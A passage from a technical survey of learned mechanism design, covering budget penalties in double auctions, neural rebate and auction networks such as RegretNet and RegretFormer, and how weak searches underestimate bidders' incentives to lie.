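to the objective. This is positive exactly when v − c is above λ/(1 + 2λ), so the best rule allows those trades and no others.

### When the penalty becomes a profit motive

The designer in this example wanted to avoid a deficit. But D is negative when the operator has a surplus, so the penalty also rewards profits. G already includes whatever the operator keeps, so the objective counts a dollar of the operator's money as 1 + λ dollars and a dollar of the traders' money as one. Once λ passes 1/2, the optimizer cancels worthwhile trades to increase the operator's profit, which the designer never asked for.

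At λ = 1 the rule is truthful and voluntary and runs a budget surplus, but the traders get 30 percent less than they would at λ = 1/2. A designer who checks only for deficits would not notice this loss.

As λ grows, the threshold approaches 1/2, the threshold a profit-maximizing broker would choose. Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024), in *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker*, studied how much of the gains from trade remain under such a broker. If both valuations are uniform, whatever their ranges, at least half of the efficient gains remain. This example is the worst case, since the gains are 1/12, half of the efficient 1/6. For other distributions, the remaining share can be arbitrarily close to zero, even when buyers' and sellers' valuations have the same distribution.

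A broker with the wrong objective can do more damage when it has better data and a better optimizer. Suppose buyers and sellers share one distribution, and the broker has seen only one past valuation from each side. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the broker offers the buyer the larger of the two as a price and the seller the smaller, at least 1/12 of the efficient gains survive on average. No such minimum holds for a broker who knows the distribution and maximizes profit perfectly.

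In an example from Di Gregorio and colleagues, a broker tries to maximize profit from trades between a seller and a buyer. Half the time, the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 1/2. The other half, the cost is slightly above 0 and the value is 1. A broker with one fixed price for buyers and another for sellers earns at most 1/2 on average. The optimal rule earns almost 3/4 by charging the buyer 1/2 when the seller reports a cost of 0 and 1 when the seller reports the higher cost. The difference in cost is tiny, but the broker can use it to infer the buyer's value.

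### The weight that balances the budget

The second-best rule is the one with the highest gains from trade among rules that are Bayesian truthful, voluntary and free of subsidy. In the uniform example it has t = 1/4 and preserves 27/32, or 84 percent, of the efficient gains. The weight that produces it, 1/2, is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which relaxing a constraint improves the objective. If the designer lowers the threshold from 1/4 by a tiny amount ε, the gains rise by 3ε/16 and the deficit by 3ε/8, so at this margin each extra dollar of subsidy adds half a dollar of gains.

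This rate depends on the market, so a designer cannot choose the right weight just by deciding how much deficits matter. Suppose every buyer's value rises by 0.8, to a range of 0.8 to 1.8, while costs still range from 0 to 1. The weight that balances the budget falls to about 0.27. A designer who keeps the old weight of 1/2 gets an average surplus of about 0.08 and reduces the gains from trade from 0.781 to 0.751. If values rise by 1 instead, a fixed price of 1 is efficient and the right weight is zero.

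Liu and colleagues also put a multiplier on the budget condition to prove their guarantee that at least half of the efficient gains are preserved. They constructed distributions for which the preserved share is arbitrarily close to half, so no better general guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed the guarantee between 0.317 and 0.736. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to markets with many buyers, sellers and items. The extension requires that valuations are independent across traders, that values and costs add up across trades, and that any permitted set of trades stays permitted when some are dropped. One trader's values for different items may be related in any way.

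Designers can use the guarantee as a test. If an optimizer has to ensure only Bayesian truthfulness in such a market and returns a rule that preserves less than half of the efficient gains, either the search stopped too early or the objective penalizes something besides a deficit. The impossibility theorem does not explain a loss that large.

### Three ways to penalize a deficit

The calculation so far penalizes the signed average deficit, so surpluses on some trades offset deficits on others and an overall surplus earns a reward. Changing the objective to G − λ·max(0, D) removes that reward. The optimizer behaves as before up to λ = 1/2, but at any higher weight it stays at t = 1/4, because raising the threshold further would lower G without reducing the penalty, which is already zero. The designer then only needs a weight that is large enough.

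Many programs square the penalty to make the objective smoother. With a penalty of (ρ/2)·max(0, D)², the effective weight is ρD, which shrinks as the deficit D does. The optimizer stops when ρD is close to 1/2, leaving a deficit of about 1/(2ρ). With ρ = 1,000 the deficit is about 0.0005, and no finite weight removes it.

A budget that balances on average can still be far out of balance on a single trade. At t = 1/4, the operator loses 1/2 when v = 1 and c = 0, and earns 1/4 when the gain from trade is just large enough for the trade to happen. A platform with many trades and some savings could absorb the losses. *Online Two-Sided Markets* (2025), which studies markets that repeat over many rounds, distinguishes balance in every round from "global" balance, which is required only over all rounds together.

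If Bayesian truthfulness is enough, the operator can balance every trade without losing any gains from trade. In the uniform example, the rule still allows trade when v − c is at least 1/4, but the buyer now pays the seller a single price of (v + c)/3 + 1/6, so the operator handles no money. Neither trader ever loses. As Babaioff and colleagues note, whenever valuations are independent, payments that balance on average can be changed to balance in every trade. However, the price in the example depends on both reports, so truthfulness is best only for traders who don't know the other's report. A buyer with value 1 who knew that the seller's cost was 0 would report 1/4 and pay 1/4 instead of 1/2.

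This repair is not available when truthfulness must be a dominant strategy. Babaioff and colleagues, adapting a result by Drexl and Kleiner, show that any such rule that never runs a deficit and doesn't use randomness trades only when some posted price would also trade. At a posted price p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p and the seller with probability p. The average gain when both accept is 1/2, so the expected gains are p(1 − p)/2, which are highest at a price of 1/2, where they equal 1/8. Protecting the operator from every deficit, rather than from deficits on average, therefore loses one ninth of the second-best gains.

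A designer could instead penalize single deficits without forbidding them. Under the threshold rule, single deficits average (1 − 2t)³/6. At a weight of 3/4, the best threshold is 1/4, and it scores 9/64 − 1/64 = 1/8, the same as the posted price. Above 3/4, the posted price beats every threshold rule, but an optimizer that can only adjust the threshold will never find the posted price. As the weight rises, this optimizer raises t towards 1/2, because single deficits disappear only at 1/2, and it ends up with the profit-maximizing broker's rule. The table assumes that the search covers posted prices as well as threshold rules.

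| What a very large weight penalizes | Resulting rule | Gains from trade | Operator keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | Threshold of 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Average, only when it is a deficit | Threshold of 1/4 | 0.141 | 0 on average |
| Every single deficit | Posted price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 0 on every trade |

All three penalties could carry the same label, "budget penalty", in a program.

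### A neural network for double auctions

Suehara, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Double Auction Mechanism*, trained a neural network called DoubleRegretNet to run markets with several buyers and sellers, each trading at most one unit. It has three parts. One turns the bids into a probability of trade for each pair of a buyer and a seller, another sets what each buyer pays, and the last sets what each seller receives. The design prevents the network from charging buyers more than they bid or paying sellers less than they asked, so individual rationality always holds. The other goals enter through the quantity that training minimizes, the loss:

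−W + Σᵢ (λᵢRᵢ + ½ρRᵢ²) + λ_B·B + ½ρB².

W is the average gains from trade in a batch of sampled markets. Rᵢ is trader i's average regret, where regret is the most the trader could gain by misreporting. B is the average of the individual markets' deficits, so a surplus in one market cannot offset a deficit in another.

After every 100 batches, the program raises each of the weights λᵢ and λ_B by ρ times the remaining violation, so the designer does not have to guess them. This method, the augmented Lagrangian, keeps increasing the pressure until the violation is close to zero, which a squared penalty with a fixed weight cannot do. B is never negative, so the program never rewards a surplus.

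The simplest test had one buyer and one seller with uniform valuations. The theory predicts a posted price of 1/2 when each individual deficit is penalized, and the network learned a price of about 0.5. Suehara and colleagues then compared the network with VCG and McAfee's rule in larger markets. VCG is efficient but runs a deficit, while McAfee's rule avoids deficits by giving up some trades.

| Buyers × sellers | McAfee: gains | VCG: gains | VCG: deficit | Network: gains | Network: deficit | Network: regret per trader |
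|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.376 | 0.437 | 0.220 | 0.413 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.236 | 0.683 | 0.00007 | 0.005 |
| 5 × 5 | 1.074 | 1.135 | 0.227 | 1.123 | 0.00015 | 0.010 |

In the smallest market, the network recovers about 60 percent of the gains that McAfee's rule gives up, with almost no deficit. This is consistent with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out meeting all the goals exactly, because the network falls short of efficiency by 0.024 and still has a small deficit and small regret. McAfee's rule is also just one simple rule without a deficit, and the theorem allows other rules to do better.

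The results for the two smaller markets come from a coarse grid of valuations in multiples of 0.1, which gives extreme values too much weight. Efficient trade in the smallest market creates gains of 0.437 on this grid, but would create only 0.400 with continuous valuations. The test of the largest market used 10,000 random samples instead, so its result is better evidence.

In that largest market, the network preserves 98.9 percent of the efficient gains. The second-best rule preserves about 99.0 percent, according to the priority-score calculation for five buyers and five sellers. That rule only has to be Bayesian truthful and balance its budget on average, while the network was trained to aim for dominant-strategy truthfulness and never run a deficit. It would be surprising if a rule that fully met these stricter requirements came so close to the best result possible under the weaker ones.

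The remaining regret may explain part of the result. Each of the ten traders could gain about 0.010 on average by lying while the others tell the truth. These gains add up to about 0.10, about twice the network's lead of 0.049 over McAfee's rule, under which nobody gains by lying. The experiment did not test whether traders would find the profitable lies, or how much trade would remain if they did. Training can also underestimate regret.

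Suehara and colleagues conclude that their mechanism gives participants more utility than McAfee's rule. However, their welfare measure includes any money the operator keeps, and the loss does not depend on how the operator and the traders divide the gains. The comparison therefore supports a claim about total gains but not about the traders' share.

### Learned rebates

Budget penalties also appear in programs that design VCG rebates, where the goal is to return as much money as possible without returning more than the mechanism collected.

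Manisha, Jawahar and Gujar (2018), in *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms Through Neural Networks*, trained the first networks to return payments to bidders as rebates. The loss added the square of any deficit for every sampled set of bids, with a penalty weight of ρ = 1,000. One version maximized the average rebate, and another maximized the share of the payments returned in the worst case.

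For identical items, the best possible worst-case share is known, so the learned rules can be checked against it:

| Bidders, items | Proven optimum | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 0.733 | 0.739 |
| 7, 3 | 0.524 | 0.538 |
| 10, 2 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

Manisha and colleagues report that the network achieves the theoretical values, but its results slightly exceed them, which no valid rule of this kind can do. Either the learned rebates sometimes exceed the money collected, as one would expect from a squared penalty, or the samples missed the worst cases. The errors are around 1 to 3 percent and can be detected only because somebody had already proved the optimum.

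The more interesting results cannot be checked this way. With one item, allowing rebates that are not weighted sums of the bids raised the average share returned from 67 to 84 percent for three bidders and from 90 to 96 percent for five. These improvements look too large to be only penalty errors of the size seen above, but the experiment does not show how much would remain if the network could never run a deficit.

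An and Du warn that in learned mechanisms "soft constraints may fail silently", and later work on rebates is a clear example. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) describes the usual approach as a cost function that combines the mechanism's objective with a penalty for violated properties. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, kept this approach but replaced a sampled check with an exact one.

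A group must decide whether to build something that costs 1, such as a bridge, and builds it if its members' values for it add up to at least 1. A rule's score is the share of the highest possible total utility that the group is certain to keep after payments. For one learned rule with ten people, testing on 10,000 random sets of valuations gave an estimated score of 0.765, but the true worst case was 0.685.

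Guo finds the true worst case with a mixed-integer program, an exact search method that works here because the network is built from simple on-off pieces. The valuations that cause the largest violations are then added to the training data. Fixing one bad case can make another worse, so the program also revisits old cases.

A final step turns the penalty on deficits into a guarantee that the mechanism never runs one. If the largest possible deficit is ε, the designer adds ε/n to the charge of each of the n people. The mechanism remains truthful because the extra charge does not depend on anyone's report. The group's guaranteed share falls by at most ε.

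Guo used this method to find rules for four and five people. The rules' scores come within 0.0001 of the theoretical upper limits, which are 2/3 for four people and 5/7 for five. The best earlier rule for four people had reached 0.625, and nobody had known whether the limits were attainable. But the exact check requires a separate yes-or-no variable for every network node and every person, so it works only with tiny networks. The network for 20 people had just six nodes. It scored 0.29 below the theoretical limit, though slightly better than the best rule designed by hand.

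## Measuring the incentive to lie, and how the measure fails

Most auctions designed by neural networks are only approximately truthful. Training penalizes regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. The program has to estimate regret by searching for each bidder's most profitable lie, and if the search misses profitable lies, the auction looks more truthful than it is. Training against such a search can favor auctions whose profitable lies are hard to find over auctions in which bidders gain nothing by lying.

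### How RegretNet works

Dütting and colleagues built RegretNet to maximize revenue in auctions with several items, for which nobody has found a general solution like Myerson's. In the simplest version, a bidder values a set of items at the sum of their individual values, so each bidder reports one number per item. Two networks take the full table of bids as input.

For each item, the allocation network produces one score per bidder and one for leaving the item unsold. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so it can never allocate the same item twice. The payment network produces a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays that fraction of the value they reported for what they receive, averaged over any lottery. Individual rationality therefore holds by design, as in DoubleRegretNet.

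Nothing in this design makes the auction truthful, so training has to do it. The regret of bidder i is

Rᵢ = E[ max over v′ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ].

Here uᵢ(vᵢ; v′, v₋ᵢ) is the utility of a bidder with true valuation vᵢ who reports v′ while the others report their valuations v₋ᵢ truthfully. The difference is the gain from the best lie, and E averages it over the assumed distribution of valuations. The gain is never negative, because the truth is one of the possible reports, so an average of zero means practically nobody can gain by lying.

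Training repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a batch of 128 auctions from 640,000 sampled sets of valuations.
2. For each bidder in each auction, it starts from a false report and adjusts it 25 times in the direction that raises the bidder's utility. It saves the result as a starting point for the next time it meets the same auction.
3. It treats the gains from these lies as the regret, and adjusts both networks to lower the loss −P + Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ + ½ρ(Σᵢ Rᵢ)², where P is the revenue.
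4. After every 100 batches, it raises each λᵢ by ρRᵢ.

The last two steps are the augmented Lagrangian method, which DoubleRegretNet also uses. One pass through the sample takes 5,000 batches, so the program updates each λᵢ 50 times per pass. If a bidder's regret stayed at 0.01 and ρ were 1, λᵢ would rise by 0.5 in each pass. The program raises ρ every two passes, so training gives more weight to revenue early on and to truthfulness later.

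Dütting and colleagues proved that low regret on a large enough sample carries over to new valuations. But regret in their theorem is the gain from the best possible lie, so the theorem doesn't cover errors from a search that fails to find that lie.

### The original results

With one bidder and two items, each worth an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best truthful auction earns 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554 with a regret below 0.001. With two bidders and two items, nobody knew the optimum. RegretNet earned 0.878, against 0.862 for the best truthful auction that earlier computer searches had found. With three bidders and ten items, it earned 5.54 with a regret below 0.002, while running a separate Myerson auction for each item earns 5.31. Dütting and colleagues measured regret in these tests with a much stronger search than they used in training, taking 2,000 steps from each of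 1,000 random starting points.

No truthful auction can earn 0.554 in the first market, and Dütting and colleagues attributed the excess to the small remaining regret. They thought regret was highly unlikely to explain the larger lead in the second market as well. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) supports this view, reporting that a network that is truthful by construction earns about 0.876 in that market.

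Older methods can leave regret too. The linear program that took 69 hours enforced truthfulness only at the five values it allowed per item. When Dütting and colleagues tested its auction on values between those five, the average regret was 0.019, and some bidders paid more than their outcome was worth to them.

### Stating the trade-off

The programmer chooses how fast λ and ρ rise, and this choice strongly affects the result. In *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) trained RegretNet for three bidders and ten items using three schedules that Dütting and colleagues had chosen for different markets. Revenue ranged from 4.83 to 5.88, and regret from 0.0007 to 0.0047. The lowest revenue is below what separate Myerson auctions earn. The bidders and the seller's goals were the same each time, so the schedule alone determined how much truthfulness was traded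 for revenue.

Rahme and colleagues replaced the schedule with a fixed loss, −(√P − √R) + R, where P is revenue and R is the total regret of all bidders. The square roots come from a theorem about how much revenue remains when an approximately truthful auction is made exactly truthful. Their system, ALGnet, also replaces the search during training with a second network, the misreporter, which takes the valuations and outputs a false bid for each bidder. Training becomes a game in which the misreporter is trained to find profitable lies and the auction network is trained to raise revenue while leaving few such lies. The misreporter saves time because it can reuse what it learned from similar auctions. ALGnet's results were close to RegretNet's. With three bidders and ten items, ALGnet had revenue of 5.56 and regret of 0.0019.

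*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the designer set a regret budget, the largest acceptable total regret as a share of revenue. A budget of 0.001 means that the bidders' possible gains from lying should total no more than one dollar for every 1,000 dollars of revenue. The loss is −P + γR, where P is revenue and R is total regret. During training, the program changes the weight γ in proportion to log(R/P) − log(budget). The weight rises when measured regret exceeds the budget and falls when regret is below it, which pushes regret toward the budget. The budget starts loose and tightens gradually, because a strict budget at the start can trap the network in an auction with low revenue and no regret.

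A regret budget is much easier for a decision maker to understand than a schedule for λ and ρ. Ivanov and colleagues used a regret budget to train RegretFormer, a network built from attention layers. With three bidders, ten items and a budget of 0.001, RegretFormer earned 6.12, while RegretNet trained with the same budget earned 5.59. Both had a measured regret of about 0.002 per bidder.

### How a search misses a profitable lie

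In some auctions, the highest bidder wins one item and pays their own bid. If a bidder values the item at 0.8 and the only rival bids 0.5, bidding truthfully earns nothing, because the bidder pays 0.8 for something worth 0.8. The best lie is a bid just above 0.5, which gains almost 0.3.

A gradient search, the kind all these systems use for testing, moves the bid step by step in whatever direction raises the bidder's utility. Whether it finds the best lie depends on its settings:

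- If it starts at 0.3, the bidder loses, and would also lose with a slightly higher or lower bid. The search has no slope to follow, and the measured gain is zero.
- If it starts at 0.9 with a step size of 0.001, it moves in the right direction but has only reached 0.6 after 300 steps. The measured gain is 0.2.
- If it starts at 0.95 with a step size of 0.1, it jumps from 0.55 to 0.45, where the bidder loses, and stays there. The measured gain is again zero.

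Neural networks usually smooth out such jumps, but a steep rise between two nearly flat stretches causes the same trouble. The problem gets worse with more items. If a search succeeds only when it starts in the correct half of the range for each of ten items, a single random start succeeds one time in 1,024. The chance that at least one start succeeds is 25 percent with 300 starts and 62 percent with 1,000.

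Suppose an optimizer is choosing an auction for one item and two bidders with uniform values, and its search misses every lie. If the bidders were truthful, the pay-your-bid auction would collect the winner's full value, 2/3 on average. The best truthful auction, with a reserve of 1/2, earns only 5/12. The optimizer would therefore choose the pay-your-bid auction and record a regret of zero, although the true regret is 1/6 per bidder. In equilibrium, bidders would bid half their values and the seller would collect 1/3, less than the 5/12 from the rejected auction.

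Ivanov and colleagues checked for this danger, because RegretFormer's higher revenue could have come from a poor search for lies. They took the lies that the search had found for each network and tried them on the others. With three bidders and ten items, the lies found for RegretNet gave RegretFormer a regret of 0.0018, less than the 0.0022 from the lies found for RegretFormer itself. They found no sign that RegretFormer's regret had been underestimated. The same check did find a problem with EquivariantNet, a network that seemed to earn more than RegretFormer when both were trained on a mixture of auction sizes. The search had missed profitable lies for EquivariantNet, and its average regret turned out to be 0.010, against 0.004 for RegretFormer.

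Passing this check is weak evidence of truthfulness, though. The lies all came from similar searches, which may have missed the same ones, and a lie that helps a bidder in one auction may not help in another.

### Four networks measured again

In January 2026, You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, tested RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet, a network that also uses public information about bidders and items. The standard tests for these networks used very different searches:

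| Network | Starting points | Steps from each | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

You et al. first swapped the search settings, using three bidders and ten items. Under ALGnet's settings, RegretFormer's regret rose from 0.005 to 0.144, but RegretNet's seemed to fall from 0.0016 to 0.0004. A search that is strict for one network can therefore be lax for another, so using the same settings for every network does not make a comparison fair.

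For ALGnet, the main problem was stopping the search too early. Increasing the search from 300 to 1,000 steps nearly tripled the measured regret, from 0.0016 to 0.0046, while adding more starting points after that made little difference. With five bidders and ten items, the most intensive search took 217 hours and gave a regret of 0.0052, while one with fewer starting points and steps took three hours and gave 0.00015.

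To test the reported figures without relying on gradient search, You and colleagues derived a lower bound on regret. Their program changes a bidder's report for one item at a time, trying 1,000 evenly spaced values while the other reports stay truthful. With ten items this takes 10,000 trials per bidder, whereas trying every combination would take 10³⁰. The bidder could use any of these lies, so the true regret is at least the largest gain among them. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the bound is 0.00217. ALGnet's own search had given 0.00156, which is therefore too low.

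The bound can be too low when the best lie changes several reports at once. You et al. therefore used the best single-item lies as starting points for a guided gradient search. With ten items, ten starting points use one lie each and an eleventh combines them all. For RegretFormer, they added 240 randomized starts, some near the truth, some near the combined lie and some anywhere. With two bidders and two items, they could check every possible lie on the grid, and the guided search for ALGnet came within 0.00001 of the true regret. With five bidders and ten items, it matched the result of the 217-hour search in 1.2 hours.

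With three bidders and ten items, the guided search gave these results:

| Network | Regret, original search | Regret, guided search | Revenue if all are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's regret was more than 70 times what its original search had found, as You and colleagues note in a shorter version of the paper. Its budget allowed a total regret of 0.1 percent of revenue, but the three bidders could gain a total of 1.10 by lying, or 18 percent of revenue. That total exceeds RegretFormer's lead of 0.64 over RegretNet, so the lead is not evidence of a better auction. CITransNet's regret rose too, from 0.00011 to 0.00069 in one market and from 0.00024 to 0.00482 in another.

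With two bidders and two items, tightening the regret budget from 0.001 to 0.0001 cut the regret found by RegretFormer's original search by 93 percent, from 0.00059 to 0.00004. The regret found by the guided search fell by only 15 percent, from 0.0217 to 0.0183. The tighter budget therefore mainly reduced the regret that the original search could find, and bidders had almost as much reason to lie as before.

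The RegretFormer that You and colleagues tested may differ somewhat from the published one, since the original paper reported a regret of 0.0018 and revenue of 6.12. Such a difference could change the exact size of the increase. But every gain that a search finds comes from a lie that a bidder could tell, so apart from sampling error, the guided search can only underestimate regret.

The published RegretFormer's revenue also suggests that the auction is not truthful, and this check needs no search for profitable lies. Jiang and colleagues proved that no dominant-strategy truthful auction can earn more than 0.892 with two bidders and two items whose values are uniform. Ivanov and colleagues had reported revenue of 0.908 for RegretFormer in that market, with a regret of only 0.0005. RegretNet also earned about 0.908 when Jiang and colleagues ran it, although its original result of 0.878 is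 below the limit. But an auction that earns less than the limit may still reward lying. RegretFormer with the tighter budget earned 0.862 and still had a regret of 0.018.

### What a low average leaves open

RegretNet's regret of 0.0016 held up under the guided search. But like all the regrets above, it is an average over bidders and sampled auctions, and even an accurate average can hide large gains from lying. An average of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can gain 0.001, or that one in 500 can gain 0.5 and the rest nothing. An average of R guarantees only that gains of x or more occur in at most a share R/x of cases, and a bidder who can recognize those cases has a strong reason to lie in them.

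Regret also measures only what one bidder can gain by lying while everyone else is truthful. When several bidders lie, each one's most profitable lie may change and may gain them more.

The seller can lose far more from a lie than the bidder gains. Suppose a single bidder values an item at 1 or at 0, with equal probability. The auction sells the item for 1 to a bidder who reports 1, and gives a bidder who reports 0 a free 1 percent chance of getting it. The high-value bidder gains only 0.01 by reporting 0, so the average regret is 0.005. Expected revenue is 0.5 if the bidder is truthful, but zero if the high-value bidder lies.

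Published comparisons always report the revenue an auction would collect if bidders were truthful. With one bidder and two items, Ivanov and colleagues reported that EquivariantNet had revenue of 0.586 and a regret, the bidder's gain from lying, of 0.00065. The best truthful auction earns 0.550, so EquivariantNet's reported revenue was at least 0.036 higher than any truthful auction could collect, even though its regret was below 0.001.

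### When approximate truthfulness is enough

There are still good reasons to accept a small regret. The definition lets each lie depend on the rivals' exact bids, which real bidders in a sealed auction do not know. A bidder who must choose one report without knowing them can gain no more than the regret on average, and usually gains less. The bidder also has to find a profitable lie, and You et al. needed a carefully designed search to do so even with full access to the networks. However, a bidder who takes part in many similar auctions could learn by trial and error.

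The gain from lying also has to be worth the effort. With three bidders and ten items, total value averages at most 7.5. RegretNet collects 5.54, which leaves a truthful bidder an average utility of at most 0.65. The best lie adds 0.0016, which many bidders would reasonably ignore. Under RegretFormer, a truthful bidder gets at most 0.44 on average, and lying can add 0.37.

Another defense is that an approximately truthful auction can sometimes be converted into an exactly truthful one. Rahme and colleagues prove this for a single bidder, using a result they credit to Nisan. The seller offers the bidder every outcome the original auction could produce, at a discount of ε on each price. The program then picks the best offer for the bidder's reported valuation, so the bidder has no reason to misreport.

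The discount keeps the bidder from switching to a much cheaper outcome for a tiny gain. At the original prices, switching gains the bidder at most their regret r. A discount of ε makes it more attractive to stay with the expensive outcome, by ε times the difference in price. The bidder therefore switches only if the price difference is at most r/ε. On average, the new auction earns at least

(1 − ε)(P − R/ε).

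The best discount is ε = √(R/P), which guarantees revenue of (√P − √R)².

In the example with the free 1 percent chance, a 2 percent discount is enough to remove the incentive to lie. The high-value bidder then gains 0.02 by buying the item, more than the 0.01 from lying, and the seller keeps 98 percent of the expected revenue. The general formula guarantees only 81 percent because it has to cover worse cases.

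Because of the square root, even a small regret can cost a lot of guaranteed revenue. In a test by You and colleagues with one bidder and two items, RegretNet had revenue of 0.553 and a regret of 0.00023. The formula guarantees that a truthful version earns at least 0.531. Selling both items as a bundle at one fixed price is exactly truthful and earns 0.544, which is more than that guarantee. The converted auction might also earn more than its guarantee, but a seller would have to run the conversion to find out.

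For several bidders, Rahme and colleagues cite proofs of a similar result for Bayesian truthfulness. They describe the dominant-strategy version as a major open problem. They nevertheless use the same formula, with total regret, as a score for comparing auctions, and with three bidders and ten items the ranking depends on the search:

| Network | Score with regret from original search | Score with regret from guided search |
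|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| ALGnet | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| RegretFormer | 5.58 | 2.07 |

The better search reverses the order of the three networks. Separate Myerson auctions have no regret, so their score is their revenue of 5.31, which is higher than any score in the last column. The networks' scores may be too pessimistic, since they come from a worst-case guarantee. But they give reason to doubt that these networks would earn more than the older auctions once bidders respond to the rules. Ivanov and colleagues write of their strictest budget, under which RegretNet earned only 5.02 in this market, that if any incentive to lie is highly undesirable, classic mechanisms may bring in more revenue and are also guaranteed to be truthful.

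### Features inside a network that raise or lower regret

In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (November 2026), Kong, Liu and colleagues looked for the parts of a trained network that affect the incentive to lie. The network was a CITransNet trained for two bidders and five items. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. For each pair of a bidder and an item, it used at most 32 of its 512 features.

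Kong and colleagues then switched each feature off, halved it or doubled it, and measured the effect on outcomes such as revenue, bidder utility and the share of value that bidders pay. For 165 features, the outcome moved steadily in the direction they had predicted. They searched again for profitable lies at each strength of these features. Strengthening 26 of them significantly raised regret, strengthening 17 significantly lowered it, and strengthening the other 122 had no clear effect.

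The largest increases in regret came from features linked to bidder utility and to payments. Doubling one feature, which is typically active when a bidder wins with little competition and pays little, raised average regret by 0.033, probably because it made that outcome more attractive to imitate with a false report. But while 17 of the payment features raised regret, 11 lowered it. The balance also differed between networks. In a network for a single item, 37 features raised regret and 43 lowered it.

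A language model wrote the descriptions of the features, and they are only rough. When the model used them to predict whether a feature would be active in other auctions, 63 percent of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

More seriously, the regret figures may be too low, because the search can miss profitable lies. Kong and colleagues ran 200 steps of size 0.001 from each of 20 starting points, and repeated this three times. CITransNet's original search used the same number and size of steps from more starting points, and You and colleagues found that it understated regret by factors of 6 and 20. Kong and colleagues used the same starting points at every strength of a feature, which makes the comparisons less noisy. But a change that moves a profitable lie out of the search's reach would look the same as one that makes lying less profitable,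 so some of the 17 features that seem to lower regret may only make it harder to find.

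## Rules that are truthful by construction

A designer can also restrict the optimizer to rules under which no participant can gain by lying. Training then needs no penalty weight for regret and no search for profitable lies. But the best rule for the designer's goal may not be among those the optimizer can search.

### A menu for one bidder

The simplest rule of this kind is a price list. Before seeing any bid, the seller fixes a menu of bundles with prices, plus a free option to receive nothing. The bidder reports a value for each item, and the program picks the option with the highest reported value minus price. The report cannot change the options or their prices, so a lie cannot get the bidder a better option than the truth would. The free option guarantees individual rationality.

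Dütting and colleagues built such a network, RochetNet, alongside RegretNet. It learns the menu itself, including each row's price and the probability of receiving each item. Training samples bidders and adjusts the menu to raise the average payment. A small price rise can make some bidders switch to another row, and gradient methods cannot handle such abrupt changes. During training, the program therefore blends the rows, giving the most weight to those the bidder likes best. After training, it always picks the bidder's favorite row.

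When one bidder's value for each of two items is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the menu with the highest revenue has four rows. The table shows what each row is worth, after payment, to three possible bidders.

| Row | Price | Values 0.8 and 0.1 | Values 0.6 and 0.5 | Values 0.5 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Item 1 | 0.667 | **0.133** | −0.067 | −0.167 |
| Item 2 | 0.667 | −0.567 | −0.167 | −0.367 |
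| Both | 0.862 | 0.038 | **0.238** | −0.062 |

The first bidder buys item 1, the second buys both and the third buys nothing. Over all possible bidders, 54 percent buy the bundle, 13 percent buy only one item and a third buy nothing, so the seller earns an average of 0.549. Selling each item separately at its best price, 1/2, earns an average of 0.5.

Every truthful rule for one bidder is equivalent to some menu, so using menus excludes very little in that case. The number of rows can still matter, however. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2024) cites a proof that the best menu may need infinitely many rows when the bidder's values for two items are correlated. The larger restriction is that RochetNet handles several bidders only if the seller can sell the same item to all of them, as with digital files.

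### Affine maximizers

A seller with one copy of each item cannot simply hand every bidder a menu, because two bidders may pick the same item. Affine maximizer auctions avoid this clash by choosing a single allocation for everybody. They extend VCG with a weight wᵢ for each bidder and a boost λ(A), positive or negative, for each allocation A. The auction picks the allocation A* with the highest score

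Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ(A) + λ(A),

where bᵢ(A) is the value that bidder i reports for what they get under A. Bidder k then pays

pₖ = (1/wₖ) · [ max over A of (Σ_{i≠k} wᵢbᵢ(A) + λ(A)) − (Σ_{i≠k} wᵢbᵢ(A*) + λ(A*)) ].

This mechanism is VCG when all weights are 1 and all boosts are 0, and it is truthful for the same reason as VCG. Bidder k's utility is the score of A*, computed with k's true value and divided by wₖ, minus an amount that k cannot influence.

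In an auction for one item, a boost of 1/2 for keeping the item sets a reserve price of 1/2. Boosts can also handicap a strong bidder. Suppose one bidder's value lies between 0 and 1 and another's between 0 and 2, and the boosts are −1/2 for selling to the first and −1 for selling to the second. If the values are 0.8 and 1.2, adding the boosts gives scores of 0.3 and 0.2. The first bidder wins and pays 0.7, as in Myerson's auction for these bidders.

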